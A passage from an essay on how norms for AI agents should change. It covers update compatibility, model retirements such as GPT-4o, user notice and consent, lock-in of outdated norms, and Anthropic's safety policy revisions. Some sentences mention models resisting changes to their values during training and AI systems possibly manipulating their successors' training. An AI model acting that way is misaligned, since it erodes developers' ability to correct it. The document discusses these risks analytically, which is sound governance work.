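*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the classic experiment on habits of checking, which predates today's agents. Online workers sorted objects as defective or not with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the true answer for no reward. Accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

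After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers the update introduced no new kinds of error, and they earned more. For others Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than if there had been no update. A worker who accepted everything would have gained a cent per object from either update, so the people who lost out were those who had learned when to trust Marvin.

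Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what people have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Retraining a simple hospital-mortality model on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved its predictions, but its compatibility score was only 40%. Adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that fitting the penalty to each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average, though the benefit varied a lot between users.

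These experiments used simple classifiers, and it is unclear whether anyone has used language-model agents to repeat the one with paid workers. The score carries over to norms by analogy. The firm's agent used to ask about ten purchases and still asks about four of them, so the new norm's compatibility is also 40%. The public may have had good reasons to choose the new norm, but a company can use the score to see how many of its users' habits have become unsafe.

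### Replika and GPT-4o

Replika is an AI companion app. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide, without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and the share that mentioned refunds rose from 0.10% to 3.30%.

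People who post about an app on Reddit are not typical users, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original, on a scale up to 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

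The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning after a harmful change, but came nowhere near eliminating it. When nothing had changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference. Companies should therefore not offer a choice of versions when an update only clarifies the norms. In a further experiment, even a plain improvement in language skills raised mourning from 13.9 to 21.4. These experiments measured reactions to imagined updates to companions, which are much more personal products than shopping agents.

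GPT-4o shows what can happen in a general-purpose product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's style. It retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That share is small, but it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the figure counts people on free plans, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher.

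*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o protest. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, and 27% described emotional attachment. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to demand rights as other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This suggests that people object to how a change is imposed as well as to the change itself. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and the study can't show that losing choice caused the demands.

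A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the protest up to March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and classified them with a language model. Among the posts that demanded something specific, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. Only 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice, and 1% for compensation. Many of the protesters wanted an explanation, which takes little effort to give. The sample consists of protesters, though, and Wu hasn't yet checked the classification of demands against human readers.

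Users' accounts of what they have lost can also be wrong. Protesters called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to measure such claims, which it says nobody had done before, and its title rejects the most common explanation, that the models had become less empathetic. A company should therefore test what changed as well as ask users about it.

### How much notice users get

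Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any final retirement of GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. The table compares this with the notice given for later retirements from ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's release notes and, for the latest one, the copy on Releasebot.

| Model | Announced | Leaves ChatGPT | Notice |
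| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

GPT-5.6 Sol became available in ChatGPT on 9 July and will be there for about five and a half months in total, with some exceptions for special programmes. Anyone who learns how it behaves has little time to use that knowledge.

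Organisations get better terms than individuals when a model is retired. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps selected older models available for a limited period while an organisation finishes projects or updates its assistants. A freelancer may depend on an old model just as much but has less bargaining power, as Wu points out.

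In *Deprecation commitments*, Anthropic instead promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview included a request for more support for users who value a particular model, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in Kellogg's *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (2025). Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the effect on such users among the drawbacks of retirement. Stored weights let a company bring a model back, but they don't help anyone whose work stops in the meantime. Claude Opus 3 was retired on 5 January 2026 but remains available to paying users, an exception according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

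### Model changes and norm changes

All these notices are about models. A company can also change a norm without changing the model, by editing the agent's instructions. When it does replace the model, the new one may interpret the same norm differently. Users notice only that the agent behaves differently, and often can't tell why.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced its revised Model Spec and, in a separate note, an update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering in ChatGPT. The update applied to free and low-cost plans but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. OpenAI did not specify in either note which models already followed the new Spec. A Plus subscriber who read both would know that the published norms had changed and that their main model hadn't, but not whether to expect different behaviour.

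A company can also change an agent's behaviour through its settings. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could move some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 10 January 2026, the company accidentally and without warning shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in its "Extended" setting, and restored it 25 days later. Neither change altered a norm, but an agent that thinks for less time may judge less carefully whether a purchase needs approval. A single notice should therefore cover the model, the norms and the settings, and describe their combined effect on the agent's behaviour.

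### Writing the notice

The most useful notice tells each user what will change for them. The company can replay the small firm's purchases from last month under the new norm and send it a notice like this: "From 1 May, your agent will no longer ask before refundable purchases, even large ones. It will start asking before every purchase you can't return. Under this change, it would have skipped 6 of last month's questions and asked 20 new ones." The notice can link to the norm's full text and the public's reasons for it in the company's version record.

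The notice period should depend on how often people use the agent. Someone who books travel once every 90 days has only about a one in three chance of booking during a 30-day notice period. The company should therefore also show the notice the first time the agent would behave differently for a user, however long ago the norm changed.

A long notice period can add to the adoption delay. It may add nothing, though, if it starts when the public's decision is published and runs while the company tests the new norm. If only the first half of a change is urgent, the company can introduce that half first. Extra prompts can start within days for people at their desks, but the company should wait the full notice period before removing a prompt.

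### Permissions granted under the old norm

A user might connect a bank account to an agent that asks before spending more than 500 dollars. If new norms later let the agent make a refundable purchase of 5,000 dollars without asking, the permission covers more than the user agreed to, even though its wording hasn't changed. The company should then ask for consent again.

The company shouldn't ask users to reconfirm every permission. Someone with 12 permissions will probably click through the list, much as most testers of Claude Code approved a planted dangerous command. If the new norm makes only two of the 12 riskier, the company should ask about only those two. Until the user answers, the agent should follow both the old and new norms, so that users don't lose a protection by not replying.

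Consent is more complicated in an organisation because an administrator can accept the new norm for the whole firm, but the employee whose card the agent uses may have to explain the purchase. The administrator should therefore see which internal checks depend on the old prompts, and each cardholder should hear about the change directly.

### Choosing between versions

A company could let people choose between the old and new norm for a limited period while they adapt. This takes less work than keeping an old model, which, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out, adds to the work of support, evaluation and safety monitoring. But if users can choose between the old and new forms of ten norms separately, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to test, so a company can offer this choice for only a few norms at a time.

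There is also an objection in principle to letting people opt out of deliberated norms. The public made one decision for everyone, and it means little if anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. Suppose a new norm forbids agents to hold several restaurant tables for the same dinner. If 100 out of 1,000 diners keep the old norm and hold three tables each, they still tie up 200 tables they won't use. They also get the best choice of restaurant because everyone else follows the rule.

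Letting users choose is easier to justify when they bear the consequences. A forum may know what most people want from an approval prompt, but not that a particular user is blind and finds every extra prompt slow to answer. People should be able to keep a prompt indefinitely if they want more protection than the new norm gives. They should be able to opt out of a new prompt only for a limited time, because a company that wants fewer interruptions could design the settings screen to steer everyone towards opting out.

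Users should have no choice about some safety changes, such as those that stop harm to other people or close a loophole that criminals are using. The company should still explain these changes to users and restrict no more than the danger requires. Replika had a good reason to keep children away from sexual content immediately, but that reason didn't apply to adults. Seven weeks later, the company let users who had joined before February 2023 restore their old companions.

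A further problem is that a vocal group can win back what it has lost, as OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 showed. Wu's study covered 6,270 accounts, more than the 503 participants in the Stanford forum, but the accounts were self-selected, while the forum was nationally representative. A company shouldn't reverse a deliberated norm because of a hashtag campaign, but it can treat a large protest like a petition, as a reason to open a review, and give the protesters more time to adapt in the meantime.

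The forum could settle much of this in advance. When participants choose a norm, they can also vote on whether users may depart from it, in which direction and for how long. A personal exemption would then be part of the collective decision. The period of choice should have an end date set from the start. The people still on the old norm shortly before that date will be those who depend on it most, and the company should contact them individually instead of extending the period for everyone.

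## How outdated norms become locked in, and how norms become too easy to change

A norm is locked in when it stays in force because changing it has become too hard, whether or not people still want it. For example, an old norm may never go away if a company keeps extending the period in which people may stay on it. The opposite failure is a norm so easy to change that it stops protecting people as soon as someone finds it inconvenient. The usual remedy for each failure makes the other worse. Requiring a large majority for every change makes it harder for a company to remove a norm it dislikes, but also harder for the public to replace a norm it no longer wants.

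### Why old norms stay

Once a company publishes a norm, others build on it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. Such frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can revise its own policy, but it can't revise the laws and competitors' policies that drew on it.

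Products also come to depend on existing norms, and frequent revision can lock those norms in by leaving too little time for a change to pay for itself. Suppose 400 firms would each have to spend 50,000 dollars to adapt their purchasing systems to a better approval rule, or 20 million dollars in total. If the better rule is worth a million dollars a month to users, it takes 20 months to recover that cost. But if everyone expects another revision after 12 months, the new rule would be worth only 12 million dollars before it is replaced, and the firms will defend the old one.

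Some groups also profit from the old norm. A firm that sells software for handling approval requests might earn $5 million a year from a rule that costs ten million users $2 each. Together the users lose four times what the firm earns, but few will complain over $2, while the firm can afford a lobbyist to defend the rule.

Other norms last because nobody revisits them. If an interim ruling causes no scandal, the company has little reason to pay for a forum, and after two years its engineers and users will treat the ruling as settled.

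Models can also pass old norms on to their successors, because developers use existing models to write training examples and grade new models' answers. A grader that learned to treat 500 dollars as the limit for purchases may mark down a successor that follows the new rule. If each model keeps 70% of its predecessor's tendency to follow the old rule, the third successor has 34% of the original tendency. If each keeps 95%, the third has 86%. Grading new models against the forum's own decisions would weaken this effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also considers the more worrying possibility that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors. In experiments, models have resisted changes to their values during training.

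### A loop between AI and public opinion

Outdated norms may also become locked in through a feedback loop in which people pick up opinions from AI systems, forums collect those opinions, and developers train the next systems on them. This cause is harder to notice because each new round of deliberation would seem to confirm the old norm. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a general version of this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that it will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

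In their mathematical model, people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight *λ*₁, and each person then adds the AI's answer to their own evidence with a weight *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. People make the mistake of treating the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns the result and repeats it to them. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, the group locks in a false belief when

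(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each round trip then multiplies the recycled confidence by about four, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon make no difference and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the group finds the right answer. Numerical simulations showed the same threshold, with groups finding the right answer when the left side was 0.9 and missing it when it was 1.1.

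For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust probably shrinks as groups grow, since a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. An AI with a hundred million users therefore doesn't automatically meet the condition.

They also simulated the loop in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future young people. These agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had learned its views from them. On each of the four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, agents that started in two opposing camps were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows that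 the loop can work in ordinary language, but not how strong it is among people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside.

For evidence on real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts at the top and specific ones at the bottom. They then measured how varied the users' concepts were:

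diversity = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log T

*T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and *B* is the number in the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. The score is 1 for unrelated concepts and 0 for identical ones. In a tree of a million concepts, if the smallest branch containing a random pair always had 1,000 concepts, the score would be 0.5. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

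The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The evidence was stronger around the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. At all three switches with enough data, the trend in diversity bent downwards, although the results on other measures of diversity were less clear for one switch. The researchers also analysed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and when they wrote. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

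The loop is a plausible cause of lock-in for agent norms, but not an established one. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Something else may have changed around the same dates, and they don't know why diversity dropped. They recommend randomised experiments with people. The evidence is also limited when applied to agent norms. People who bring up a narrower range of ideas in a chat haven't necessarily changed their minds about what an agent may do, and the mathematical model is about a fact with a true value, which a norm doesn't have.

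Organisers can still take simple precautions. In the model, lock-in happens because recycled opinion outweighs new evidence, so briefings should rely on test results and incident records instead of an AI's summary of what people already think. Organisers could also compare the views of heavy users of AI with those of people who rarely use it. A difference would help them decide what to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the loop exists, because heavy users may have learned something from experience.

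### Could AI fix values for millions of years?

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI able to do the intellectual work people do would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Computers can store a detailed specification of those values and correct copying errors. AI systems that hold the values could apply them to new situations, and other copies could check those systems for drift. An institution run by such systems wouldn't lose its purpose when its founders died. If it also had more economic and military power than any rival, nobody outside could stop it. The paper doesn't predict that this will happen.

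Ordinary norm sets meet almost none of these conditions. Developers can't yet get models to follow a published text reliably, let alone hold the same values for centuries. People still write the norms, interpret them and replace the models every few months. A company with a bad approval rule also faces pressure from competitors, courts and customers. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that an outdated approval rule would last more than a few years. The argument becomes more relevant if models gradually replace people in the process, for instance by interpreting the norms, grading their successors and representing the public in deliberation.

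### When a norm begins to bind

A company can easily keep a norm that doesn't hurt its business, but it may try to loosen one that would delay a product or drive customers away.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a disputed example of a norm that was too easy to change, although the public never deliberated on it. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic tied safeguards to capability thresholds and pledged to pause if a model was about to cross one before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic now commits to delay highly capable models only when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it doesn't yet match them. The first commitment ends when Anthropic no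 longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement of the new version:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but couldn't show that it was high either, and by the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had moved towards competitiveness.
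- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described one level of security as "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years, and that meeting the matching requirements might have meant pausing for years. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. If he is right, a norm that is too hard to change can fail without anyone amending it, because people start to misjudge whether its conditions have been met. He wants it to be "hard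 to change good policies for bad reasons", but doesn't want every change to be hard.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the rewrite broke its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

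Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest change to a pledge the company wouldn't keep. The new version also kept existing safeguards and added a public risk report every three to six months. Their main worry is that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

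The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had mitigated the risks from models with misaligned goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later. However, Anthropic had already done related work without being forced to, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It also delayed a new model by six weeks later in 2026, which shows that it could hold back without the pledge, although the delay was much shorter than the pause Karnofsky feared.

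Anthropic's reasons are serious, and the old pledge may well have been badly designed. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a constraint, because in both cases the change comes when the norm is about to restrict the company. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance. Nobody outside the company's structure has to agree. That would be unacceptable for a norm the public chose, even if every change were an improvement.

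### How small changes wear a safeguard down

A company can also weaken a norm in small steps. The table shows four changes to Anthropic's policy, drawn from Williams and Freund and from Anthropic's version log (2026).

| Date | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | The interval between evaluations went from three months to six, after one round ran three days late | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, where earlier it had needed an "extreme emergency" | Looser |
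| May 2025 | A security standard stopped covering all sophisticated insiders, where earlier it had excluded only those working for a state | Looser |
| April 2026 | The Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |

Anthropic had reasons for these changes, which are easy to find in the log. For example, it argued that a three-month interval led to rushed and worse tests. It called the change for insiders a minor revision, but made it in the same month it first activated that level's safeguards. The loosened exception for rivals is perhaps the best illustration, since most people remembered the pledge but not the footnote that qualified it.

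A running total would help prevent this kind of erosion. For a deliberated norm, organisers could count the permanent test cases from the last public round in which users now have less protection. Any loosening that would take the total past 10% would need a new public round. If each exemption removes 5% of the remaining approval requests, the company could make two on its own, for a total of just under 10%, but the third would need a new public round.

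### Nineteen years

The tension between lock-in and instability predates AI. Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation has the right to bind the next, so every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He took the number from mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. He thought the power to repeal laws was not an adequate substitute for expiry, because in practice factions, corruption and procedural obstacles prevent the majority from always getting its way fairly.

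Madison replied the following year that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age and might lapse before anyone had agreed on a replacement.

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have had an average lifespan of about 19 years, the same as Jefferson's number. Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, probably because a country that can adjust its constitution has less need to replace it. More detailed constitutions also tend to last longer, which is surprising if precise rules go out of date faster. One explanation is that groups who negotiated the details want to preserve the text and fix it.

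Constitutions are only loosely comparable to norms for AI agents. They often end through coups, wars or revolutions, not because their wording is out of date. They also govern the institutions that change them, whereas a company can rewrite its norms in an afternoon. A long life doesn't prove that a constitution is good, since a bad one can survive because nobody dares to challenge it. Flexibility may not be what makes constitutions last, because countries with stable politics may be more likely both to choose flexible constitutions and to keep them. The timescales also differ. OpenAI has published a new Model Spec every 4.2 months on average, and 19 years is about 54 times as long.

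The comparison still suggests that small amendments can prevent a complete replacement. Anthropic kept its demanding higher safety levels until it rewrote the whole policy. A set of norms with a reliable way to correct a single rule might not need such a rewrite, in which public decisions can easily get lost.

### How large a majority to require

The most obvious protection against hasty change is a higher voting threshold. The table shows the chance that a forum of 500 people approves a change, given the level of support for it in the whole population. It assumes that the 500 are chosen at random and answer independently.

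| Support in the population | Needs 50% | Needs 55% | Needs 60% | Needs two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 55% | 99% | 50% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

If a simple majority can change a norm, an evenly divided public would change it about every second year by chance alone. A 55% threshold would prevent nearly all of these accidental changes, and a change that 60% of people want would still pass almost every time. A two-thirds threshold would block that change in 999 forums out of 1,000, locking in a norm that most people want to change. Most norms therefore need a threshold only slightly above half, though it should be a little higher in practice because people in the same discussion group influence each other.

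A threshold doesn't help if nobody holds a vote. A duty to reconsider fixes this by requiring a public decision by a certain date, even if the decision is to keep the norm. If the decision is late, the old norm stays in force, so the remaining risk is lock-in. Under a sunset clause, the norm would instead expire, leaving the gap that Madison feared. Protections should therefore come with a duty to reconsider, and permissions with a sunset clause.

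Reconsidering a norm can also be a formality if people favour whatever already exists. Organisers could test for this bias, as they could with a provisional text, by telling only half of the participants which text is current.

### Protecting the way norms change

A company that can't change a norm directly may be able to change the procedure instead. It could raise the number of signatures a petition needs from 100,000 to a million, or choose a friendlier evaluator. If a norm needs two public votes to change, but the board alone can abolish that requirement, the requirement protects the norm only as long as the board chooses to keep it. Changing the procedure should therefore need at least as much support as changing the most protected norm it governs.

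The procedure shouldn't be impossible to change. Ovadya and colleagues point out that an organisation has to be able to bind itself technically or legally before it can really hand over decisions. But if a forum turns out to leave participants uninformed, a legally fixed procedure would force everyone to keep following the forum's bad decisions. A slow route for amending the procedure avoids this.

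If lawmakers want to give deliberated norms legal force, they should write the procedure for setting the norms into law, rather than the norms themselves. A statute could require companies to follow the version the public process most recently approved. Copying the current text into the statute would lock it in, because legislators would have to amend it each time agents changed. But a law that refers to a changing text gives lawmaking power to the body that writes the text, and some legal systems restrict this. Legislators might therefore keep the right to reject a new version within, say, 60 days.

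### Tiers for the approval norm

The approval norm combines statements that should rarely change with numbers that may need to change every few months. Placing them in separate tiers lets a company update the numbers without putting the norm's purpose at risk. These tiers determine how hard a norm is to change, unlike the Model Spec's authority levels. The contents and thresholds below are a proposal.

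| Tier | Content | How it changes | When someone must reconsider it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | People stay in control of important actions that agents take for them | 55% in each of two forums, a year apart | Every four years |
| Rule | Ask for approval before finalising an action, with listed exceptions | 55% in one forum | Every year |
| Numbers | The payment limit, within a range the public has set | An independent evaluator applies the approved formula | Every three months |
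| Procedure | Who can start a round, who pays, and the thresholds in this table | The same two votes as the purpose, and the organisers' consent | Every four years |

Two votes a year apart protect the purpose better than one vote with a very high threshold. If opinion is evenly split, the chance that both votes reach a 55% majority is about one in 6,000. If 60% of people want the change and still want it a year later, both votes pass about 98% of the time. Public anger after an accident could produce one majority, but it would have to last a year to produce the second.

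The purpose tier should contain only statements that don't depend on what agents can do, since their time horizons could grow eightfold between the two votes. "Ask before finalising an action" doesn't belong there, because it can stop working when an agent takes thousands of actions a day. The first forum would also have to settle what the purpose is. If participants cared mainly about preventing losses, the table's statement about control would be wrong, and protecting it so strongly would lock in the drafter's mistake.

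A company that wants to replace approval prompts with an automated check can add the check immediately, but removing the prompts changes the rule and requires one forum. If participants accept the check for file edits but not for payments, the organisers add an exception for file edits and leave the rule's purpose unchanged. The company can't avoid payment prompts by raising the payment limit to a million dollars, because that is outside the approved range. It also can't count advance approval of a year's purchases as "control", because the running total of test cases would show that most of the approval requests had disappeared.

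People outside the company can also start the process. If users find the prompts useless but the company wants to keep them, perhaps because they shift blame for mistakes onto the user, a petition can bring the rule before the next forum. Its participants can change the rule with a 55% majority, and the company has no veto.

The arrangement's main weakness is that someone has to decide which tier a sentence belongs to. A company might present an exception as a numerical limit, for example by setting the limit for refundable purchases so high that no purchase reaches it. The organisers should therefore assign the tiers when the forum approves the text. Moving a sentence to a less protected tier should follow the current tier's rules for changing a sentence.
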